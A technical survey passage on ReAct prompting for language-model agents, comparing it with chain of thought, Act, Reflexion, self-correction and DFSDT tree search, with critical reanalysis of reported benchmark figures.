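In one reasoning error specific to ReAct, the model kept repeating the same thought and tool call, and getting the same result, until it ran out of steps. Yao and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, is the cause. Without randomness, a model that has made a bad choice is unlikely to try a different one. Each repetition also stays in the context, which may make another repetition more likely.

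Agents without free-form thoughts got stuck too. In the knife task, the Act agent picked up the knife and tried to clean it in the sink before walking to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens." The agent then moved between countertops, tried again from the wrong place, and kept repeating the same loop. The ReAct agent avoided this because it had written down that the next step was to go to the sink.

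### Switching between ReAct and self-consistency

Chain of thought reasons more flexibly and ReAct is more factually accurate, so Yao and colleagues combined them using two rules. Under the first, the agent starts with ReAct and switches to self-consistency if it hasn't answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. This saves some runs that would otherwise end in a loop.

The second rule starts with self-consistency and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets fewer than half the votes. With 21 samples, the model keeps a top answer that gets 11 votes but searches Wikipedia if it gets only 10. The rationale is that a model tends to repeat the same answer when it knows a fact, while its guesses vary. The rule can't catch mistakes the model makes consistently.

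Starting with ReAct worked better on HotpotQA, and starting with self-consistency worked better on FEVER. Much of the gain over plain ReAct comes from the voting, since self-consistency alone scored 33.4 on HotpotQA, 1.7 points below the best combination. On FEVER, the better combination scored 4.2 points higher than self-consistency alone. Both combinations needed only three to five samples to match self-consistency with 21 samples.

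### Results in a household game and a web shop

ReAct gained much more on tasks that consist mainly of acting. ALFWorld has six types of task, and a single game can have over 50 locations and take an expert program more than 50 steps. Yao and colleagues wrote three demonstrations for each type and put two in each prompt. Varying the choice and order of the two gave six prompts, and they tested each on the same 134 games. They compared the results with BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories for each task type.

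| Method | Average success (%) | Best success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | not given | 45 |
| ReAct | 57 | 71 |
| ReAct with restricted thoughts | 48 | 53 |
| BUTLER | not given | 37 |

The "best" column gives the score of whichever prompt did best on the test games (for BUTLER, the best of eight runs), so it partly reflects luck. If all six prompts were equally good and each gave the agent a 50% chance of winning any game, scores over 134 games would vary with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 134), or about 4.3 points. The highest of the six scores would on average be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, or between 55% and 56%.

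ReAct's best score of 71% should therefore be compared with Act's best, 45%. Comparing one method's best score with the other's average would misstate the gap. ReAct averaged 57%. The paper gives no average for Act, but it reports that ReAct's relative gain over the six matched runs averaged 62%, which would put Act's average near 35%. Even ReAct's worst run, at 48%, beat the best runs of Act and BUTLER. In a blog post about the paper, Yao and colleagues gave the figures 45, 71 and 37 without saying they were best scores.

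Best-of-six is also different from pass@6, which would count a game as solved if any of the six prompts solved it.

WebShop, the other benchmark, is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets a request, such as a nightstand with a nickel finish for under $140, and succeeds if it buys a product that meets every requirement. With one demonstration in the prompt, Act succeeded on 30.1% of 500 requests and ReAct on 40.0%. An agent trained on 1,012 human trajectories succeeded on 29.1%, and expert humans on 59.6%.

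The results varied with the model as well as the method. With ReAct prompts, GPT-3 scored higher than PaLM on ALFWorld (78.4% against 70.9%) but lower on WebShop (35.8% against 40%), according to the results Yao published with the code.

### What the tool results and the thoughts contribute

Chain of thought and ReAct both use written reasoning, but only ReAct has tools, so comparing them shows roughly what tool results add. Tool results helped on FEVER but not on HotpotQA, and made invented facts rarer in both right and wrong answers. They can also supply information newer than the model or the benchmark. One HotpotQA question asked about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created, and only ReAct, of the four basic methods, found the current figure. The comparison isn't possible in ALFWorld and WebShop, because an agent can't do those tasks without seeing the results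 of its actions.

ReAct and Act have the same tools, so the difference between them comes from the thoughts. It was about 2 points in question answering, 10 in the web shop and 26 between the best runs in ALFWorld. Within ALFWorld, ReAct's lead was largest when the agent had to heat, cool or clean an object before putting it somewhere, and smaller when it only had to move or examine one. Without thoughts, the agent often failed to divide a goal into steps or lost track of where it was. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean. The Act prompt printed in the paper still contains one thought, apparently by mistake.)

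Any written comment might have helped, whatever its content. To test this, Yao and colleagues built a version of ReAct modeled on *Inner Monologue* (2022), a method for controlling robots that keeps adding feedback from the environment to the model's prompt. In this version, labeled "restricted thoughts" in the table, the agent wrote frequent thoughts but only about its goal and the current step. Its demonstrations included no thoughts about when a step was finished, what came next or where an object was likely to be.

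The restricted version averaged 48%, nine points below ReAct. In the knife task, it skipped the cleaning, put the dirty knife on the countertop, and then repeated that it needed to put the knife there. The content of the thoughts therefore seems to matter, and some of it is guidance from the people who wrote the demonstrations, such as looking for lettuce in the fridge. But the restricted version also wrote thoughts more often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of content from that of frequency. The restricted version even beat ReAct on cleaning tasks, averaging 59% against 39%.

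Thoughts can affect later actions. In one ALFWorld run that had failed, a person deleted an invented sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. The hints also gave the agent help it hadn't had before.

Yet a model's actions don't always match its written thoughts. When asked for a 16-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips, the Act agent bought the first product on the list, which was the wrong flavor and cost $85. The ReAct agent compared the products and chose a suitable one. In its last thought before buying, it settled on the pack of 6, but it then clicked on the pack of 16, as the user had asked. In a case like this, the thought can't fully explain the right action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later varied the position and content of the thoughts separately to find out what the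 thoughts do.

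## Which part of a ReAct prompt does the work

Three features of the ReAct prompts for ALFWorld could each explain their success. Thoughts appear between the actions, the thoughts contain useful advice, and both demonstrations solve the same type of task the agent is given. Yao and colleagues varied the advice once, in the version with restricted thoughts, but they always matched the demonstrations to the task.

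In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University varied the parts of a ReAct prompt separately. They concluded that the position and content of the thoughts make little difference, and that the model mostly imitates demonstrations that closely resemble its task. Their results support the claim about demonstrations better than the claim about thoughts.

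### How the experiment worked

Verma and colleagues took Yao's published code and changed only the demonstrations. In one demonstration, the agent has to find an apple and put it on a side table. It writes a thought listing likely places, looks in the fridge and on several tables, and finds the apple in the garbage can. It then writes a thought about taking the apple and another about putting it down. The prompt has no list of valid commands, so the agent has to learn the wording of commands such as "put apple 3 in/on sidetable 1" from the demonstrations.

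The researchers tested four models in April and May 2024. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct played the same 134 games as in the original study. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus cost more to run, so they played only 60, ten of each task type. At 95% confidence, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points with 134 games and 13 with 60.

The table gives success rates, in percent, for the changes to the thoughts.

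| Thoughts in the demonstrations | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| All at the start, no names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo text | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Sentences in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| None, but two failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
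| Only explanations of two failed actions | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

### Moving the reasoning to the start

In the first change, the apple demonstration opens with one long thought that plans to look for an apple in a list of places in turn, take it, and put it on the side table, and the rest of the demonstration is only actions. The agent copies this pattern, writing one plan and then acting on it.

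All three OpenAI models improved by 17 to 20 points without thoughts between the actions. Claude's score fell by four games out of 60, which could easily be chance. The thoughts were therefore unnecessary in this game, and they seem to have lowered the OpenAI models' scores.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, an extended version of the study by Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), includes a game that suggests how writing thoughts throughout a task can hurt an agent. The agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. With the original prompt, it found the pencil, went to the first shelf, and wrote that the shelf was empty, so it needed another one. The second shelf had a mug on it, so the agent wrote that it needed an empty one. It eventually left the pencil on a desk and failed. With a single plan at the start, it succeeded. An agent that writes only one thought also has more steps left for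 acting.

But the single plan contains the same advice as the scattered thoughts, so the experiment shows only that the agent didn't need to stop and think along the way. It may still have needed to think beforehand. Planning everything in advance also suits ALFWorld because nothing in the house moves unless the agent moves it. Bhambri and colleagues point out that this version of the prompt wouldn't be possible in an environment that changes by itself. It would also have been little use for the Apple Remote question, where the agent couldn't plan a search for Front Row until its first search turned up the name.

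The researchers then made the opening thought more general by replacing names such as "apple" and "sidetable" with "the object" and "the desired location". All four models scored 3 to 11 points lower than with the named plan. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that specific names help because the new game has similar ones, which would mean that the content of the thoughts makes some difference.

### Changing what the thoughts say

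The placebo test is the most direct check on whether the content of the thoughts matters. Verma and colleagues replaced the thoughts in the demonstrations with the stock phrase "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The models tended to copy whatever kind of thought the demonstrations contained, so the agent wrote thoughts with no information about the task. If ReAct's success depended on useful content in the thoughts, scores should have fallen sharply.

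The two GPT-3.5 models changed by less than 4 points, and GPT-4 rose by 13, or eight games. Claude, the most successful of the four with the original prompt, fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18. Chance would rarely produce a drop that large, even with only 60 games. The claim that content has minimal influence therefore fits the three GPT models but not Claude.

Reversing the order of the sentences within the thoughts changed scores by less than 7 points. This result doesn't show whether the models used the thoughts. Verma and colleagues treat it as a sign that they didn't, but a model that understood the thoughts should also be unaffected, since the information is the same. The researchers make this point themselves when they introduce the test.

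Two other versions added mistakes to the demonstrations. In the apple task, the agent tries to close a cabinet while standing at the fridge, and later tries to put down the apple before picking it up. Each time, the game returns "Nothing happens." One version includes a thought explaining each failure, such as that the agent doesn't have the apple, and the other has no thoughts.

GPT-4 more than doubled its score when the prompt included the mistakes and no thoughts. Verma and colleagues conclude that weak guidance about past errors can work better than ReAct's guidance about what to do next. However, this version adds mistakes to the original prompt and also removes every thought, so either change could have caused the improvement.

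### Removing the thoughts altogether

The 2025 version of the study helps separate the two, because it includes the Act prompt, which has the same demonstrations without thoughts or added mistakes.

| Success in ALFWorld (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
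| No thoughts, two failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

GPT-4 won 42 of 60 games without thoughts and only 16 with them. It scored 60% with the added mistakes, lower than with plain Act, so its improvement over ReAct probably came from removing the thoughts. The mistakes may have helped GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude a little, since both scored 9 or 10 points higher with them than with Act.

Claude is again the exception, winning 26 games with no thoughts, 34 with ReAct's thoughts and 18 with the placebo. These results roughly fit the idea that useful thoughts help and useless ones hurt. GPT-4 shows nearly the opposite pattern, so the effect of thoughts in this game depends heavily on the model.

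Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. The 2024 paper reports a ReAct score of 44.7% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, and the 2025 paper reports 50.7%. With the higher score as the baseline, the failed actions slightly lower this model's success rate instead of raising it. Bhambri and colleagues also added 95% confidence intervals, but the widths match a sample of 100 games for every model. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60, so their intervals are too narrow.

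### Answers the program couldn't read

GPT-4's ReAct score of about 25% is surprisingly low, given that PaLM reached 71% in its best run with the same kind of prompt. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct doesn't carry over well to newer models. Trouble with the output format may be part of the reason.

Every Claude model scored zero with the original prompt. The researchers fixed this for Claude 3 Opus by adding an instruction to give one action at a time and always start with the action. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. GPT-4o, which they tested later, scored zero with every version of the prompt because it kept writing justifications before its actions, and the program couldn't parse that output. The researchers chose not to loosen the parser for one model. That kept the comparison consistent, but a model can therefore fail this test without being bad at planning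 or finding objects.

The same problem affects another piece of their evidence. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct made an invalid next action 40% of the time, GPT-3.5-Turbo 80%, and Claude 3 Haiku 90%. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't turn their thoughts into actions. But Haiku failed to write correctly formatted actions in any game, so its 90% probably has little to do with its thoughts.

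Bhambri and colleagues also tried the simulated web shop, where PaLM had succeeded on 40% of requests with ReAct. None of their models reached 10% with any prompt. They suggest that their random sample of requests may have had less in common with the demonstration. There were too few successes to compare the prompts. GPT-4, for example, succeeded in four of 50 attempts with Act (8%) and two of 50 with ReAct (4%).

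### Examples from a different task

The last set of changes made the demonstrations less like the task but kept the style of the thoughts the same. Success rates are again in percent.

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Different goal location, wasted moves | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
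| Shortest possible solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| One of each of the six task types | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One matching, one from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

When both demonstrations came from another task type, all four models nearly always failed. This is the study's clearest result, since a fall from 34 wins to 4 is so large that the sample size hardly matters. Verma and colleagues find it damning because the task types share up to 80% of their actions, and they think a model that could reason would work out the rest.

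A less damning explanation for part of the collapse is that the demonstrations often leave out a command that the task needs. The researchers paired the task types arbitrarily, and five of the six pairs have this problem. For instance, an agent that has to heat something sees two demonstrations of moving objects. Its prompt doesn't contain the command for heating, and the game accepts only certain wordings, so a person would have to guess too. Hsieh and colleagues found the same problem with demonstrations of cloud commands.

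Two smaller tests on GPT-3.5-Instruct largely avoid this objection. In one, the demonstrations show how to put one object somewhere, and the task is to put two objects there. The demonstrations include every command the agent needs, and it only has to repeat the procedure, but its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, the demonstrations show how to heat an object and put it somewhere, and the task is just to put an object somewhere. The success rate fell from 18% to 0%. So the model did generalize poorly, although the tests cover only one model from 2023 and two types of task.

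When one of the two demonstrations comes from another task type, the results are more mixed than Verma and colleagues suggest. They write that performance falls significantly, and GPT-3.5-Instruct did drop from 44.7% to 17.9%. But GPT-4 solved only four fewer games out of 60, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude improved slightly.

For the three models that could fit them all in, one demonstration of each task type, with the matching one last, worked about as well as two matching ones. This weakens the paper's practical complaint that ReAct forces people to write examples for each specific problem, because six demonstrations are enough for all the games in ALFWorld. The complaint is stronger for an agent that might receive any request.

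The synonym test has a flaw that the paper doesn't mention. The test replaced 36 names in the demonstrations, such as "cabinet" with "cupboard", while the game kept the original names. The automatic replacement also changed parts of longer words. "Pen" became "ballpointpen", so "open" became "oballpointpen" in a command to open a refrigerator. An agent that copies this command can't open anything. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% may therefore have little to do with synonyms. But GPT-3.5-Instruct scored 47.6% with the same garbled demonstrations, so at least one model did well despite a change that should have been more disruptive than a synonym.

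The researchers acknowledge that they chose to study one household game in depth and to consider only tasks that involve a sequence of actions, and that they didn't investigate whether the generated thoughts were valid. They also mostly changed one thing at a time and tested few combinations. One combination gave GPT-3.5-Turbo all the reasoning at the start and took both demonstrations from another task type. The model succeeded in 10.4% of games, compared with 46.6% when the demonstrations matched the task type.

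### ReAct prompts on newer benchmarks

Later comparisons used newer models and more realistic tools. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) has 1,032 test scenarios built around 34 tools for everyday phone tasks, with GPT-4o playing the user. Whether a tool works can depend on the phone's state. If an agent tries to send a message while cellular service is off, the tool returns a connection error, and the agent has to turn the service on and try again. Each scenario is scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the agent's run matches a set of required steps.

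| Model | Minimal prompt | ReAct prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 63.7 |

All four changes are under one point and could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent already gets much of what it needs from error messages and the user's replies, so written reasoning adds little. That seems plausible, since an agent can often work out what to do next from a connection error but learns almost nothing from ALFWorld's "Nothing happens."

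A small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) had results unfavorable to ReAct. It used tau-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and has to follow a company's policies. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models with each of the benchmark's four scaffolds (native tool calling, few-shot prompting, Act and ReAct) on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

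| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

ReAct came last for all three models. Act is the fairest comparison because it also has the model write its calls as text but leaves out the thoughts. It completed two more tasks than ReAct with each Claude model and four more with GPT-4o. ReAct also did worse than native tool calling, even though the native scaffold ended the attempt if a call was malformed, while the ReAct scaffold let it continue.

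Still, 15 tasks is very few. GPT-4o completed six tasks only with native calling and two only with ReAct. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also repeated one cell, Claude Sonnet with native calling, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 with nothing changed. All three models show the same pattern, which is the best evidence in the table, but it is weakened by their being tested on the same 15 tasks.

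### ReAct with an example against native function calling

On one benchmark, ReAct did much better than native function calling. In *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested agents as personal assistants with 33 tools for tasks such as managing calendars, email and health data. They combined 50 instructions with 16 invented users to make 800 test cases. GPT-4o graded each result from 0 to 5 on whether the agent completed the request, considered the user's preferences, and offered useful help beyond the request.

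GPT-4o averaged 2.48 with function calling and 2.98 with ReAct, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.20 and 3.11. But the ReAct prompt also included a worked example, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effects of the example and the call format.

In one of the benchmark's two settings, the agent starts with the tools it needs. In the other, it first has to find them with a search tool. The table shows the average of the three grades in each setting.

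| Model | Setting | Function calling | ReAct with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tools supplied | 2.98 | 3.06 |
| GPT-4o | Agent finds tools | 1.98 | 2.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Tools supplied | 2.42 | 3.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Agent finds tools | 1.97 | 3.00 |

Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain comes from the setting where it has to find its tools. A model can easily learn from one example, such as the meeting-room demonstration, to search for a tool, read its documentation and then call it. The example may therefore explain most of GPT-4o's gain. DeepSeek-V3 improved in both settings, so it must have benefited from something else too, plausibly the reasoning. A fair test would give both methods the same example.

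Hao and colleagues also tried an extended version of ReAct, in which the agent first lists what a personal and proactive response would involve. This improved the grades for personalization and proactivity. The content of the reasoning may have helped, but the instruction also told the agent what it would be graded on.

### Models that already reason before acting

When ReAct was introduced, models usually wrote a tool call straight away unless the prompt led them to think first. Reasoning models think first without such a prompt, so the thoughts that ReAct calls for are a second round.

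The earlier example of a model choosing a tool call shows why this might add little. Writing a thought first raised the model's success rate from 50% to 76%. A model that has learned to write an equally good thought by itself already succeeds 76% of the time, so a second thought helps only if it adds something the first one missed. The prompt could even lower the success rate if the model imitates the short thoughts in the demonstrations instead of working through the problem in its own way.

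This can't be the whole explanation for the mixed results above. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, yet it gained almost nothing from ReAct on the phone tasks and lost more than the Claude models on tau-bench. Early reasoning models were also not especially good at using tools. When Hao and colleagues ran several with ReAct prompts on 100 of their test cases, OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 2.93, about the same as GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 1.24. The researchers suspect that these models hadn't learned to connect their reasoning with their tool calls.

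Anthropic tried to fill that gap in March 2025 with a tool called "think". It has one parameter, a text field called `thought`, and according to the description given to the model, using the tool won't fetch new information or change any data. Willison (2025) noted in *The "think" tool* that the tool does nothing at all. The model writes a thought as the tool's argument, and the thought stays in the context for the next step. This implements ReAct's idea through native function calling and works just like the "think:" lines in ALFWorld.

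Claude could already reason at length before responding, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. According to *The "think" Tool* (2025), a summary of the announcement, the tool let Claude stop partway through a response and check whether it had enough information to continue. This matters when a tool call returns an important fact.

Anthropic tested its think tool on tau-bench, according to Learn Prompting, a guide to prompting techniques. Anthropic reported "remarkable improvements" in Claude's tool use, including following policies and handling multi-step problems. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's new 'think tool' lets Claude take notes to solve complex problems* reported that the significant gains came from combining the tool with example prompts. So here too, part of the benefit may have come from the examples.

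In December 2025, Anthropic updated its advice on the tool and recommended extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature had improved and now offered similar benefits with better performance. Docker's *Think Tool*, a documentation page for agent builders, calls such a tool unnecessary for models with built-in reasoning and suggests it mainly for smaller or older ones.

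## Retrying, self-criticism and tree search

A ReAct agent makes one attempt at a task. If it makes a mistake, it has to recover from that point or risk getting stuck in a loop. Other methods let the agent retry a failed call, restart the task with a written critique of its last attempt, or return to an earlier step and try something else. None of these methods changes the model's weights, and all of them need a way to detect that an attempt has failed.

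### Retrying after an error message

Suppose an agent calls `reserve_room` with the date 03/25/2026, and the tool returns an error message that the month must be between 1 and 12. The scaffold adds this message to the context and runs the model again. The model now has information that was missing from the tool's description, and it writes 25/03/2026.

The retry works because the tool detected the mistake, the message explained it, and the failed call had no effect. Without all three, a retry may not help. The tool can't detect a swapped day and month in 03/04/2026, for example, so nothing triggers a retry. A message containing only the word "error" would trigger one, but wouldn't identify what to fix. If the tool books the room but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, a retry books the room again.

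### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had agents retry whole tasks. Their method works as follows:

1. An actor, which is a model with a ReAct or similar prompt, attempts the task and produces a trajectory τ_t.
2. An evaluator M_e scores the attempt: r_t = M_e(τ_t). The evaluator can be a set of tests, a hand-written rule or a prompted model.
3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier critiques. It then writes a new critique of what went wrong and what to do next time.
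4. The scaffold stores the critique, resets the environment, and starts the actor again with the stored critiques in its context.

The memory holds only the last one to three critiques, so the prompt doesn't grow too long. Shinn and colleagues call the method verbal reinforcement learning, although it involves no training.

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched several drawers, came to desk 1, which had both a mug and a lamp on it, and took the mug. Then it wrote that it needed to find a lamp, went to another desk, which had no lamp, and failed. In its critique, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

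The model's diagnosis was probably wrong, since the agent took the mug first on the successful attempt too. The useful part of the critique was the location of the lamp. That helps only if the second attempt takes place in the same house, with everything back where it was.

The Reflexion agent, using GPT-3, solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games within 12 rounds of retries. Shinn and colleagues report an improvement of 22 percentage points over their baseline, a ReAct agent that also got resets and new attempts but no critiques. The baseline stopped improving after six or seven rounds, so the critiques helped beyond the extra attempts. The 130 games include those solved on a retry, so the result isn't comparable with scores from single attempts, such as the 71% in the original ReAct paper.

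ALFWorld reports when a task is complete. To detect failure, the researchers used a simple rule that ended an attempt after 30 actions, or when the agent repeated the same action with the same result more than three times.

For programming tasks, the agent had to produce its own feedback by writing up to six tests for each program. With GPT-4, the method raised the success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, the success rate fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The quality of the tests explains much of the difference. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. When a wrong program passes, the agent submits it without critiquing it.

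Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the critiques separately, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust.

| Method with GPT-4 | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60 |
| Critiques without tests | 52 |
| Tests without critiques | 60 |
| Tests and critiques | 68 |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke some working programs. But each step in the table amounts to only four problems, too few to establish the size of either effect.

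Reflexion had no benefit in two other experiments. StarChat-beta, a small open model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without it. In the simulated web shop, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its critiques weren't helpful. Developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a ReAct agent that uses Reflexion and keeps at most three critiques.

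### Self-correction without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a model can find its own mistakes by critiquing its answers, without tests or a game to report errors. In a three-step prompt, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

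The table gives accuracy in percent on school math problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA.

| Model and condition | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| stopped when correct | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| no outside feedback | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
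| stopped when correct | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| no outside feedback | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

Stopping at the correct answer means the score can't fall, because the model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one. It can also make guessing look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random choice from the options it hadn't tried, two rounds would have fixed half of its mistakes and raised its score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing, compared with the 85.5% it actually reached.

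Without feedback, the outcome depends on two rates. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, b the chance that a review spoils a correct answer, and f the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

which is higher than a only if (1 − a)f > ab. GPT-4 began at 95.5% on the math problems, so f would have to be more than 21 times as large as b. A model that is usually right has little to gain from reviewing its answers unless it almost never changes a correct one.

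The wording of the review prompt also mattered. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo simply to verify its answer and explain, its math score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% with the same prompt. None of the prompts the researchers tried produced an improvement.

They also found a case where self-correction had seemed to work because the original prompt was poor. The task was to write sentences that used every concept on a list, and the feedback step stated the requirements more clearly than the first prompt did. In their rerun, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 using seven model calls. Putting clearer instructions in the first prompt gave 81.8 with one call, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

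Other work from that period mostly agrees. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), models became less accurate when a user challenged their answers. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) cites evidence that models couldn't reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases, and says that feedback from people, tools or other models is especially useful for locating errors. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), however, disputes the conclusion that models can't correct themselves.

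These experiments used models that did little reasoning before answering. Reasoning models often recheck their steps before they answer, so the exact figures probably don't apply to them. The formula still applies because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model.

Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods whose gains relied on access to the correct answers. This is true of its HotpotQA experiment, in which Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the reference and let the agent retry if it was wrong, but not of the programming experiments, where the agent had only tests it wrote itself. Tests are legitimate feedback because running a program gives the model information it didn't have when it wrote the program.

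### DFSDT, a depth-first search over tool calls

Reflexion always retries a task from the beginning, so an agent that makes five good calls and then a bad one has to repeat the five good ones. A tree search can go back to just before the bad call.

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) developed such a method to produce training data. They had collected 16,464 functions from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for tools, and wanted ChatGPT to show how to use them. Too many of its attempts failed with ReAct, so they used a depth-first search-based decision tree (DFSDT) instead. Each node in the tree is the state of the task after a particular sequence of calls, and each branch is a different choice of next call.

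Besides the real tools, the model gets two special functions, "Finish with Final Answer" and "Finish by Giving Up". The search runs as follows:

1. Start at the root, which contains the user's request and the tool descriptions.
2. Expand the current node. The model writes a thought and a tool call, the scaffold runs the call, and the call and its result become a child node.
3. Move to the child and expand that in turn.
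4. If the model calls "Finish with Final Answer", stop and return the answer.
5. If the model calls "Finish by Giving Up", abandon the node and backtrack to an earlier one.
6. Describe to the model the children already tried there, and ask for one that differs from them. Continue from the new child until the agent has an answer or runs out of budget.

Suppose a user wants to know which films are showing near the office tonight. The agent calls a cinema tool that covers only another country, tries different spellings of the city, and gives up. The scaffold backtracks to the point before the agent called the cinema tool and tells the model which call it already tried there. The model picks a general events tool instead.

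A standard depth-first search creates several children at every node, ranks them, and explores the best one first. If a model ranks n children by comparing two at a time, this takes roughly n log n extra model calls at each node. Qin and colleagues noticed that the first child generated usually ranked highest, so they skip the ranking and create one child at each node, adding another only if the search returns to that node.

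Because of this shortcut, DFSDT reduces to ReAct when the model never abandons a path. No node then has a second child, so the tree is a single line of thoughts, calls and results, and DFSDT uses the same amount of compute as ReAct. The search takes extra compute only after the agent reaches a dead end. The drawback is that the model has to detect the dead end itself, since DFSDT has no separate evaluator.

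### DFSDT and repeated ReAct at the same cost

A search uses more model calls than a single run, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts. To test this, Qin and colleagues compared DFSDT on ChatGPT with a baseline called ReACT@N, which repeats ReAct until the total cost matches that of DFSDT. ReACT@N passes if any run finds a valid solution. The table gives pass rates in percent for three kinds of instructions.

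| Method | One tool | Several tools, same category | Several tools, same collection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| Repeated ReAct | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| DFSDT | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

Repeating ReAct helped surprisingly little. If each attempt had an independent 35.3% chance of success, two attempts would pass

1 − (1 − 0.353)² = 1 − 0.419 = 58.1%

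of the instructions, and three would pass 73%. The actual figure was 44.5%. Of the instructions that a single run failed, the extra runs rescued only about 14%, so failures were strongly correlated.

This calculation assumes that the budget allowed at least two full attempts (the paper doesn't give N) and that every instruction was equally difficult. The second assumption is certainly false. The shortfall means that many instructions had a very low chance of success under the ReAct prompt, but it doesn't prove that one failure makes another more likely on the same instruction, because uneven difficulty alone reduces the gain from retries, as it does with pass@k.

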